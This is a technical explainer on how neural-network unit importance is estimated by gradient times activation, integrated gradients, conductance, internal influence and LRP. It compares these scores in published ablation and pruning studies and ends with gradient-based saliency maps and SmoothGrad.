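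Mozer and Smolensky tried the method on a network with four inputs, one of which predicted the answer perfectly. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36, but the estimated increase was only 0.46. The estimates for the other inputs were close to zero, so the method still ranked the right input first despite badly underestimating its importance. Ranking by weights was less informative, because the weights roughly followed how strongly each input correlated with the answer, even when the network didn't need the input.

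The choice of error could change the ranking. In another task, the correct output was "on" if inputs A and B were both on or if all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the general rule and the other learned the exception. With the absolute error, the average estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which put the exception unit first.

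The slope of a squared error shrinks as the error shrinks. The network learned the exception last, so this pattern still had a relatively large error and dominated the estimate. Similarly, the softmax factor in the prediction gradient gives photographs with uncertain predictions most of the weight in a class average.

When the gradient comes from the loss, the signed products for a unit tend to average out to about zero over the training images once the network has converged. Molchanov and colleagues therefore take the absolute value for each image before averaging, so their measure reflects how much a unit's effect varies between images. *Optimal Brain Damage*, a pruning method from 1990, instead treats the first-order term as zero and uses curvature to estimate the damage from pruning.

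### When the local slope is misleading

The straight-line estimate works badly if the slope changes on the way to zero, and can be too low or too high.

Gradient times activation can underestimate the effect of removing a unit. Suppose a unit outputs y = 2 and feeds the function min(y, 1), which gives 1. Removing the unit would lower the result to 0, a loss of 1. But the function is flat at y = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times activation is also 0. This problem is called saturation, and it affects the prediction gradient in the same way.

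The estimate is too high when, for example, a unit with output y = 1.1 feeds ReLU(y − 1). The result is 0.1, so removing the unit can lower it by at most 0.1. But the gradient is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1. This estimate extends a straight line past the point where the ReLU switches off, which gives a result of −1, although a ReLU can't go below 0.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* uses both situations to argue for conductance. Its conclusions hold only if the first function is min(y, 1), not max(y, 1) as printed, and the second function's input is just above 1, not just below it.

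Basic LRP doesn't avoid either error in a ReLU network. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with min(y, 1) written as 1 − ReLU(1 − y). At y = 2 the ReLU outputs zero, so the bias of 1 receives all the relevance and y receives none. In the second case, y receives a relevance of 1.1 and the bias receives −1. The basic rule therefore doesn't overcome saturation when biases receive relevance, although Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with doing so.

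Adding curvature to the estimate wouldn't help in these two cases either, because both functions consist of straight pieces and have zero curvature at y = 2 and y = 1.1. The error comes from a bend elsewhere in each function. Molchanov and colleagues ignore curvature partly because ReLU tends to make it small.

### Averaging slopes along a path

One solution is to calculate the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual image. Sundararajan and colleagues call their version integrated gradients. With a black image as the baseline, it in effect fades the photograph in from black. For pixel i, with x′ as the baseline and F as the network's output, the attribution is

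IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and computing it takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations in practice. The pixels' attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT runs the baseline through the network once and replaces each unit's slope with its average slope between the baseline and the image. This gives the right answer in both cases above (1 and 0.1) with a single backward pass.

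DeepLIFT's attributions can depend on how a network carries out a calculation. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) give the same result. With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives the two inputs attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first version but 2 and −1 in the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

### Internal influence and conductance

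Integrated gradients explain the input. There are two related ways to score the units inside the network.

*Internal influence*, from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, is the average gradient at a unit over a chosen set of images:

χ_j = ∫ (∂F/∂a_j) P(x) dx

The distribution P determines how much each image counts. With only one image, internal influence is the ordinary gradient. With all the images of a class and the class probability as the output F, it is the same quantity as Lo and colleagues' class gradient for a single unit. *How Important Is a Neuron?* uses the images on the path from the baseline to the photograph, which gives

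IntInf(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y dα

Leino and colleagues also varied the output they explained. To find out how VGG-16 distinguishes sports cars from convertibles, they explained the difference between the two classes' outputs. In one middle layer, the most influential feature map for this difference usually responded to the top of the car. When they explained only the "sports car" output for one photograph, the two most influential units responded to a wheel and the side of the car, which convertibles also have.

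*Conductance* takes into account how much the unit's output changes along the path:

Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

The factors ∂y/∂x_i convert the changes in the pixels into a change in the unit's output. Conductance therefore multiplies each small change in the unit's output by the gradient at that point and adds up the products. To score a whole feature map, *How Important Is a Neuron?* adds up the signed conductances of its units.

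In the saturated case, if y rises from 0 to 2 in four equal steps, the gradient is 1 for the first two steps and 0 for the last two. The first two steps each add 0.5 to the conductance and the last two add nothing, so the conductance is 1, the same as the effect of removing the unit. In the other case, the gradient is 0 until y reaches 1 and then 1 over the last 0.1, so the conductance is 0.1.

The following table adds two cases. In the third, the unit's output falls from 0 to −1 and passes unchanged to the network's output. In the fourth, the unit's output stays at 1 along the whole path and feeds the network's output with a weight of 2.

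| Case | Gradient | Gradient times activation | Internal influence | Conductance | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(y, 1), y = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(y − 1), y = 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output y, y = −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Output 2y, y always 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

*How Important Is a Neuron?* says that internal influence has the wrong sign in the third case, where its value is positive. The sign is wrong if the score is meant to measure contribution, but it is correct for a measure of sensitivity, because raising y would raise the output. The same applies to the prediction gradient.

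The fourth case shows that conductance doesn't estimate the effect of removing a unit. A unit with a constant value can't contribute to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline, so its conductance is 0. Removing it would still lower the output by 2. Mozer and Smolensky had noted that a bias could replace such a unit, which suggests a less drastic ablation, fixing a unit at its usual value instead of at zero.

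### Choosing a baseline

Conductance starts from a baseline image, while gradient times activation implicitly compares a unit's output with zero. These reference points differ because biases can make hidden units active even for a black image.

Suppose D, one of the original four units, has an output of 0.5 on the black image and the other three have outputs of 0. D's output falls from 0.5 to 0 along the path, so its conductance is 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5. The other conductances are still 2, 1 and −0.8. D moves from last place to second by size, although it is off for the photograph and removing it would not change the photograph's score. The conductances add up to 0.7, which is the difference between the photograph's score of 2.2 and the black image's score of 1.5.

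A unit that is off can therefore be important in one sense and irrelevant in another. Shrikumar and colleagues similarly argue that a ReLU unit can carry information by not firing. For example, a unit might respond to black areas and count towards "night scene". If it is off for a bright photograph, that is evidence against a night scene, but gradient times activation scores it 0.

Even with an agreed baseline, completeness doesn't determine a unique answer. Suppose one unit rises steadily from 0 to 1 while a second rises steadily from 0 to 3, and the network's output is the smaller of the two values. The first unit limits the output at every point, so its conductance is 1 and the second unit's is 0. But removing either unit lowers the output from 1 to 0.

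The Shapley value, a method from game theory, raises the units one at a time and averages each unit's credit over both orders. The output stays at 0 until both units have risen, so the second unit gets all the credit in each order, and each unit's average is ½. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same numbers for two inputs and consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

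## Which ranking of units holds up when units are removed?

Gradient times activation best predicts the damage when researchers remove one feature map at a time, ahead of conductance and far ahead of a gradient alone. The results are less consistent when they remove many maps at once. LRP did best in tests by some of its own developers, but it did worse than choosing maps at random in a later comparison on ResNet-50. The measures in these studies most similar to the 2015 prediction gradient are internal influence, which averages a gradient along a path, and the size of the ordinary gradient.

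### One feature map at a time

Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network, already trained on ImageNet, to recognise 200 species of birds. They then removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn and measured the change in the loss on the training photographs. Many maps had almost no effect, a few had a large effect, and removing some maps slightly lowered the loss. Maps in later layers typically mattered less, but every layer had both important and unimportant maps.

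They ranked the maps by the absolute size of this change and compared the result with seven cheaper scores. These are the rank correlations:

| Score | Within layers | All layers, raw scores | All layers, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Curvature (Optimal Brain Damage) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
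| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| How often the map is active | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Mutual information with the class | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Weight size | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Within layers, gradient times activation clearly ranked units best. Its correlation was 0.95 in the first layer and lowest in the eighth, at 0.54. In the last convolutional layer, mean activation did equally well, at 0.77.

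For a map with M positions, outputs z_m and loss C, the score on one image is

|(1/M) Σ_m (∂C/∂z_m) z_m|

and the final score is the average over images. Products with opposite signs can cancel between positions but not between images. Cancelling between positions makes sense because removing a map switches off all its positions at once, so their predicted effects add up. The convolutional gradient of 2015 squares the derivatives first, so nothing cancels within a map.

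The raw scores worked badly across layers because their scale varied with depth. Dividing by M may be one cause, since the predicted effect of removing a whole map is the sum over its positions, not the average. For a 224 × 224 image, a first-layer map in VGG-16 has 50,176 positions and a map in the last convolutional layer has 196, so dividing by M shrinks the first-layer score 256 times as much.

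Molchanov and colleagues corrected the scale by dividing each score Θ by the root of the sum of squares in its layer:

Θ̂_k = Θ_k / √(Σ_j Θ_j²)

Rescaling each layer's scores to unit length turns scores of 3 and 4 in one layer into 0.6 and 0.8, and does the same to scores of 0.03 and 0.04 in another. This removes any factor that all maps in a layer share, but it also removes real differences in importance between layers. It helped most of the scoring methods and slightly hurt the curvature score.

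The advantage of gradient times activation also depended on the task. Its within-layer correlation was between 0.60 and 0.81 when the researchers adapted VGG-16 or AlexNet to birds or flowers. But for AlexNet on ImageNet, its original training task, the correlation was 0.58 for gradient times activation, 0.57 for weight size and 0.09 for mean activation. Across all layers, raw weight size had a higher correlation (0.67) than normalised gradient times activation (0.55).

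Adaptation may explain the difference. A network adapted from ImageNet to birds still has filters for cars and furniture. Their weights can remain large although the new task doesn't need them, so ranking filters by weight size can mislead. A network that still performs its original task has fewer of these unneeded filters.

### Does the gradient or the activation do the work?

Molchanov and colleagues plotted gradient times activation against the activation and against the average absolute value of the gradient, but they didn't compare the plain gradient with the measured damage. Across all the maps, both the activation and the gradient tended to rise with the product. But among the 10% of maps with the lowest products, the activation followed the product much more closely than the gradient did.

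The maps that look safest to remove are mainly those with small outputs. A ranking by gradient alone could easily miss them, because a map can have a large gradient and still output almost nothing. This evidence is indirect, since the plots show how the factors relate to the estimated change in the loss, not the actual change.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* tests a relative of the prediction gradient more directly. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, the researchers selected the ten filters of an Inception network with the highest conductance. They removed these filters one at a time, recorded how much the score of the predicted class dropped, and correlated the drops with the conductances. They then repeated the process with three other importance scores. A second experiment made a similar comparison for a convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews:

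| Score | Photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the values follow a straight line, so they aren't directly comparable with the rank correlations for VGG-16. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 and drops of 1, 2 and 30 have a rank correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of about 0.88.

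The paper calls the high result for gradient times activation partly an artefact of the test, because removing a filter causes exactly the change that this score estimates. Conductance divides up the difference in output between the photograph and a black image, so it can be correct and still differ from the drop measured when a filter is removed.

The low correlation for internal influence is more of a concern for the prediction gradient, since both measures ignore the size of a unit's output. The paper attributes the negative correlation for film reviews to the input values, which are mostly negative in this network. The input values are one of two factors in conductance that internal influence leaves out. But the sign depends on the product of both factors, which is the change in the unit's output along the path, so negative inputs alone don't explain the negative correlation.

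The researchers also counted how many filters they had to remove before the network's prediction changed. When they removed filters in order of conductance, the prediction changed after 3.7 removals on average. Only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten removals, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs. The paper gives no result of this kind for gradient times activation.

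In the face network, by contrast, removing the ten maps with the highest prediction gradients destroyed almost all recognition. But those ten maps were nearly half of the network, whereas ten filters are about 0.2% of the 5,484 in Inception.

### Choosing filters that identify a class

The same paper also tests whether a score finds filters that are useful for recognising a whole class. The researchers chose four groups of five ImageNet classes. Two groups were similar classes (dogs and water vessels), and two were random mixtures, such as matchstick, meerkat and cheeseburger. They used about 30 images per class to pick the highest-scoring filters and to train a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. They then tested the classifier on about 20 other images per class. The average accuracies over the four groups were:

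| Score | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |

Conductance leads on average at every filter count, and its lead is largest with five filters. In the published results for individual groups, it trails only once, behind internal influence by about one test image, for water vessels with 15 filters.

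Part of conductance's advantage may come from units with constant outputs, which have zero conductance but can have a large gradient times activation. A classifier can't use such units to tell images apart. Conductance therefore suits this task, just as gradient times activation suits the removal test.

This task doesn't measure how much the original network relies on a filter. A filter could detect meerkats very well even if the later layers barely use it. Still, internal influence came third in both this task and the removal test on photographs, which have different biases. The gradient alone seems to work poorly for picking out a few important units.

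### Removing a third of a small network

Most later studies remove units to make networks smaller, which is known as pruning. They remove the lowest-ranked units first, so they mainly test whether a method identifies units the network doesn't need. A method could do well at this and still rank the most important units in the wrong order.

*Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) proposed LRP as a pruning method and compared it with gradient times activation, gradient size and weight size. Binder, Müller and Samek, who helped to develop LRP, worked on the study.

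They used the positive-only rule and summed the relevance over each filter. They started the backward pass with a value of 1 for the correct class instead of the class score, so the total relevance was the same for every image, however confident the network was.

Their first tests used networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each. The networks sorted points on a plane into two crescents, two circles or four groups. Yeom and colleagues removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked of the 3,000 units at once, without retraining. For the data with four groups, the accuracy before pruning was 95.0%, and afterwards it was:

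| Points per class used for ranking | LRP | Weight size | Gradient times activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 91.0% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 91.9% | 91.0% | 77.3% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 91.6% | 91.0% | 83.2% | 77.4% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |

Ranking by weight size uses no data points, so its result stays the same however many are available. LRP needed only about five points per class to match it. The two gradient methods improved with more data but remained behind. The comparison did not include a random ranking, which would have shown how much accuracy the network keeps when units are removed at random.

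Yeom and colleagues also checked how many units the rankings had in common. Two random sets of 250 units out of 3,000 would share about 8.3% of their members. The 250 units that LRP ranked highest overlapped with the top 250 of the other rankings as follows:

| Data | Weight size | Gradient times activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents | 8.3% | 36.1% | 36.9% |
| Two circles | 8.6% | 38.9% | 40.5% |
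| Four groups | 23.2% | 31.2% | 29.9% |

LRP and the gradient agree on the most important units about four times as often as chance would predict, although most of their choices differ. They agree much less on the lowest-ranked units. For the crescents, they share only 0.6% of their lowest 250 units, well below chance. This could happen if the two methods take their lowest-ranked units from different layers.

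Yeom and colleagues call LRP an "orthogonal" criterion, meaning it has little in common with the others. That description fits the comparison with weight size better than the comparison with the gradients, where the overlap among top-ranked units is well above chance. Surprisingly, pruning by LRP and pruning by weight size kept similar accuracy while removing very different units. A network can have several sets of units that it can do without, so a successful pruning test doesn't show that a ranking is the only correct one.

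### How much does the choice of images matter?

LRP was also more consistent when Yeom and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different random sample of ten points per class. On average, two LRP rankings shared 93% to 94% of their top 250 units, compared with 64% to 76% for the gradient and 46% to 51% for gradient times activation. All three methods were fairly consistent about the lowest 250, with overlaps of 79% to 95%.

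The rank correlations over all 3,000 units seem to contradict this, at only about 0.14 to 0.16 for LRP, 0.10 to 0.15 for the gradient and 0.07 to 0.08 for gradient times activation. Yeom and colleagues attribute the low figures for LRP to "minor local perturbations" of the order. But two rankings that agreed at both ends as closely as the LRP rankings did, and were unrelated in the middle, would have a correlation of at least 0.35. The published coefficients are therefore hard to interpret, and the overlaps are probably safer evidence.

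Yeom and colleagues attribute the instability to the slope of a ReLU unit, which jumps from 0 to 1 when the unit switches on. The positive-only rule changes more smoothly. Another possible cause is that gradient times activation, as Molchanov and colleagues define it, uses the derivative of the loss, which is very small when the network is confident. A few uncertain points can therefore determine most of the ranking. LRP avoids this because each point starts with a relevance of 1.

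The experiment changes the starting value and the propagation rule at the same time, so it can't show which of them makes LRP more stable. A gradient of the class score would be a fairer comparison. The prediction gradient has its own confidence factor, p(1 − p), and would probably be unstable for the same reason as the loss gradient.

### Pruning image classifiers

In the main experiments, Yeom and colleagues adapted four ImageNet networks to smaller tasks. They repeatedly removed the lowest-ranked 5% of filters and retrained the network after each step. For the gradient, gradient times activation and weight size, they normalised the scores within each layer, because otherwise these methods sometimes removed a whole layer and disconnected the input from the output.

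Here are some of the test accuracies after pruning and retraining:

| Network and task | Filters removed | Before | LRP | Gradient times activation | Gradient | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 15 kinds of scene | 55% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 93.1% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16, 15 kinds of scene | 55% | 88.6% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
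| VGG-16, 102 kinds of flower | 70% | 82.3% | 74.6% | 72.1% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

LRP usually gives the best ranking, but its lead over the gradient ranges from almost nothing to nearly seven points. Retraining partly hides how good a ranking is, because the remaining filters can compensate for the removed ones. Molchanov and colleagues saw the same effect when they pruned AlexNet on ImageNet with some retraining after each step. For the same amount of computation, gradient times activation was only 0 to 4 percentage points better than removing maps at random.

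The networks in the table also differ in size, although each method removed the same number of filters. LRP removed more filters from the later layers of VGG-16, where each filter takes less computation, while the gradient methods removed filters more evenly. For the scene task, the VGG-16 network pruned with LRP needed 44% more computation than the one pruned by gradient. With ResNet-50, the network pruned with LRP needed 24% more computation and kept 16% more weights. Some of LRP's higher accuracy may therefore come from removing fewer of the filters that take more computation, rather than from ranking filters better within a layer.

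The differences were much larger without retraining. Yeom and colleagues reduced ImageNet networks to three randomly chosen classes, ranked the filters with ten images per class, and repeated the experiment 20 times. They report the largest lead that LRP had at any stage of pruning, in percentage points of accuracy:

| LRP compared with | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 9.6 | 61.8 | 51.8 |
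| Gradient | 28.0 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Weight size | 27.1 | 48.3 | 30.2 |

Guessing among three classes gives 33% accuracy, so a lead of 63.6 points suggests that the network pruned by gradient was close to guessing while the one pruned with LRP was still almost perfect. These are the points on the curves most favourable to LRP, so the average lead must be smaller.

Gradient times activation did much worse here than its success with single removals would suggest. It estimates the effect of removing one map from an intact network. After hundreds of removals, the remaining maps receive different inputs, so the original gradients are no longer accurate. Recalculating the scores after each step helps, but they still don't account for interactions between maps removed in the same step.

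### Later tests of LRP pruning

LRP has many rules, and the positive-only rule may not be the best for pruning. In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer, Samek and colleagues (2024) searched for better combinations of rules. They divided each network into four parts, from the early layers to the final classifier, and allowed a different rule in each. For each combination, they measured the network's accuracy at 20 pruning levels, from 0% to 95%, and chose the combination with the highest average accuracy.

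Hatefi and colleagues found it best to calculate both positive and negative relevance and to remove the filters with relevance closest to zero first. A filter with strongly negative relevance lowers the score of the class, but the network may need it to distinguish that class from others. Molchanov and colleagues had similarly found that, in the bird network, removing the maps with the smallest absolute effects first preserved more accuracy than starting with the maps whose removal lowered the loss. Removing any one of the loss-lowering maps looked helpful, but removing them together made the network unstable.

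Hatefi and colleagues describe the epsilon rule as promising for pruning. With a small ε, this rule is close to the basic rule, which in a ReLU network equals gradient times activation for the class score. The rule that suits pruning may therefore be closer to gradient times activation than the positive-only rule is. If so, gradient times activation may have done poorly in the 2019 study partly because the study used the loss instead of the class score, or because of normalisation. Neither study separates these possibilities experimentally.

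The same work found that the rules that give the best explanations are not always the best for pruning, so a rule's success at pruning is weak evidence that its heatmaps are good explanations. How much a network can be pruned also depends on the task. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with batch normalisation could lose only a few per cent of their filters without a noticeable loss of accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but far more when they had to distinguish only three. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025), by members of the same group, extended LRP pruning to large language models.

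An independent group tested both LRP procedures a year later. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, reduced ImageNet networks to two random classes and used 30 images of each for the ranking. The following values are average accuracies over all levels of pruning up to 95%, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | VGG-16 | VGG-16 with batch normalisation | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
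|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 0.429 | 0.394 | 0.439 | 0.362 |
| LRP, ranked once | 0.719 | 0.698 | 0.759 | 0.808 |
| LRP, ranked again after each step | 0.749 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.796 |
| LRP with accuracy checks | 0.864 | 0.839 | 0.850 | 0.870 |

This confirms that ranking units by LRP can work much better than ranking them by weight size when the network isn't retrained, although the comparison doesn't include a gradient-based ranking. Recalculating the ranking after each step improved results in both versions of VGG-16 but made them slightly worse in the ResNets.

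Yasui and colleagues suggest that recalculating relevance can compound the damage to one class. If pruning weakens the network's response to that class, its filters receive less relevance and are pruned next, which weakens the response further. In some runs, the network ended up predicting the same class for every image. However, this explanation depends on the setup, because a weakened class keeps the same total relevance if every image starts with a relevance of 1 and the rule conserves it.

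Their solution is to check the accuracy for each class after every step. They combine the accuracies with the harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance. For two classes with accuracies A₁ and A₂, it is

A = 2 / (1/A₁ + 1/A₂)

Two accuracies of 0.9 give a combined value of 0.9, while 1.0 and 0.8 give about 0.89, and 1.0 and 0 give 0. If a step lowers this value, the method tries removing half as many filters. When only one filter is left to remove, it tries up to ten candidates and removes the one that does the least harm.

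The same checks raised the result for ranking by weight size on VGG-16 from 0.429 to 0.812, compared with 0.864 for LRP with the checks. They narrowed the gap between the two rankings from about 0.3 to about 0.05. How filters are removed can therefore matter more than the score used to rank them.

### LRP, conductance and internal influence on the same networks

The most direct comparison comes from Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*. They pruned three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, without retraining. ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 images, and the other networks classified ten ImageNet classes. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of weights removed, so higher is better:

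| Ranking | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal influence | 55.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 49.3 |
| Conductance | 61.5 | 22.4 | 27.1 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 44.0 |
| LRP | 65.6 | 18.2 | – | 36.9 |
| Weight size | 26.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 40.1 |
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 19.8 | 34.2 |

No attribution method did best on every network. On ResNet-18, LRP and integrated gradients did best and internal influence was about ten points behind. On the vision transformer, internal influence did best and LRP was only slightly better than random. On ResNet-50, random removal beat every method in the table, and LRP came last.

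The ResNet-50 result conflicts with the earlier studies, in which LRP had a large lead. Bauvin and colleagues point to the skip connections in such networks, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. To delete a filter completely and save memory, they also have to delete the matching filters in all the connected layers, so removing a filter with low relevance may also remove important ones. They argue that LRP pruning was designed for masking, which sets a filter's outputs to zero and leaves the connected filters in place. But the studies also differ in the number of classes and in how they measure pruning, so the skip connections may not be the only cause.

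These results are more encouraging for the prediction gradient than the single removals were. Internal influence was a poor guide to the filters behind one prediction, but it was competitive for pruning on three of the four networks. On ResNet-50, though, it did well only in comparison with other methods that also failed. Bauvin and colleagues were also introducing a competing method, and they didn't test gradient times activation or an ordinary gradient.

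The paper's own method, C-SWAP, scored 72.1, 80.3, 49.4 and 68.1 on the four networks. It disconnects each unit from the next layer and measures the relative change in the probability of the correct class. It then tests whether the change is statistically significant for any class. If the unit has no significant effect, or a harmful one, C-SWAP removes it permanently before testing the next unit. It works backwards from the last layer and removes units with a significant benefit only at the end, if necessary.

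Another version measures the effect of removing each unit from the intact network and ranks all the units once. It scored only 49.5 on ResNet-18, well below LRP's 65.6, and 42.3 on ResNet-50. So even a ranking based on actual removals can do worse than an estimate that takes little compute when many units are removed.

### What can ablation miss?

Researchers often treat the measured effect of removing a unit as the correct answer when they judge other scores, but this effect depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. Zero is a normal output for a ReLU unit that is often off. If a unit is active on every image, the later layers have never received a zero from it, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the lost information.

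A made-up example shows how this can change a ranking. Unit P always has an output between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and feeds the class score with a weight of 2. Unit Q has an output between 0 and 2, with an average of 1, and a weight of 3. On one photograph, P's output is 5.2 and Q's is 2:

| Replacement value | Drop for P | Drop for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10.4 | 6 |
| The unit's average | 0.4 | 3 |

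P ranks first if units are set to zero, and Q ranks first if they are set to their average. Setting a unit to zero measures everything it adds to the score, including the part that is the same for every image, while setting it to its average measures only what is specific to this photograph. The average also isn't always a value the unit would naturally output. For example, a unit that outputs either 0 or 10 may average 5 without ever outputting it.

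The choice of replacement value also affects which easily computed score appears to be the best. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of replacing a unit's output with zero. If h is the unit's output, h̄ its average and g its gradient, then g(h − h̄) estimates the effect of replacing the output with its average. For P and Q, this gives the correct values, 0.4 and 3, while gradient times activation gives 10.4 and 6. A test that used averages would therefore not favour gradient times activation in the same way.

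Redundancy causes a different problem. If maps A and B detect the same feature and either one is enough, a ranking based on single removals places both below a map that makes even a small contribution of its own. Removing the two lowest-ranked maps then eliminates the feature. Measuring again after removing A would show that B had become essential.

This may explain why C-SWAP did much better when it measured each unit after the earlier removals. The sentiment network in *How Important Is a Neuron?* is also redundant, with a relatively large number of influential filters for each review. Many of its filters have opposite effects on the score, so removing several together can lower the score less than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

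Measuring every remaining map again after each removal would avoid outdated rankings, but it takes too much computation. Removing half of VGG-16's 4,224 maps would take about 6.7 million runs over the data. It could still miss the best combination, because it never reconsiders a removed map. C-SWAP needs less computation because it decides about most units only once, but its result depends on the order in which it tests them. If two units are duplicates, it removes the one it tests first and classifies the other as critical.

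## How are the same ideas turned into maps of important pixels?

A pixel map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, shows a score for each pixel of an image as a colour or shade of grey. Most are computed using operations that also work on units: taking a derivative, multiplying it by an activation, or removing something and measuring the change.

### The gradient at the pixels

The saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced is the closest pixel counterpart of the prediction gradient. It takes the derivative of the class score S_c with respect to each pixel x_ij and drops the sign:

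M_ij = |∂S_c/∂x_ij|

A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, and the map keeps the largest of the three results. A high score on the map means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. The map might mark only the object's most distinctive part, so when they needed the whole outline, they used colour to extend the marked area.

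The backward pass reaches the pixels through the units. For the units j in one layer, with outputs a_j,

∂S_c/∂x = Σ_j (∂S_c/∂a_j)(∂a_j/∂x)

The first factor is the gradient at a unit, which is the prediction gradient with the class score in place of the probability. Adding up the products can hide important units. If two units both have a gradient of 0.5, and brightening a pixel raises one unit's output by as much as it lowers the other's, their products cancel and the pixel's derivative is 0.

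The choice between score and probability can also change the ranking of pixels. The derivative of the probability is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k p_k ∂S_k/∂x)

Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Brightening pixel P changes their scores at rates of 2, 2 and 0, and brightening pixel Q changes them at rates of 1, −1 and 0. For the first class, P has the larger score derivative. But P raises the score of the second class, the main competitor, just as fast, so the derivative of the first class's probability is only 0.12 for P, compared with 0.38 for Q.

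The clarity of a map also depends on how the derivatives are displayed. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found the sign of the derivatives useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. For photographs, they got clearer maps by dropping the sign, because a white ball on a dark background gives positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones, although both are evidence for "ball". They also capped the highest values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map look black.

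Some methods multiply the derivatives by the pixel values, which is gradient times activation applied to the image. The result usually looks sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph. Black pixels with a value of 0 always get a score of 0, as with most LRP rules.

### Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps often contain scattered bright pixels that seem unrelated to the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered that these pixels might actually matter to the network, or that important features might have small derivatives because the class score is saturated. They investigated another explanation, that the derivatives might fluctuate sharply between images that look the same.

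"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" tracks the derivatives for one pixel as a photograph changes gradually into a copy with noise too faint to see. The network classifies every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives vary greatly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. ReLU units make such fluctuations likely because their slopes jump between 0 and 1.

SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

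M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M(x + ε_i)

Here M(x) is the gradient map with its signs kept, n is the number of copies, and each ε_i is a fresh sample of noise with standard deviation σ. For example, the derivative of ReLU(x − 0.5) is 0 at x = 0.49 and 1 at x = 0.51. With σ = 0.1, the average derivative is about 0.46 at the first point and 0.54 at the second, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to about 0.08.

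SmoothGrad and the class gradient of Lo and colleagues both average derivatives over several inputs. SmoothGrad's average describes one photograph and its close neighbours, while the class gradient averages over different photographs of one person.

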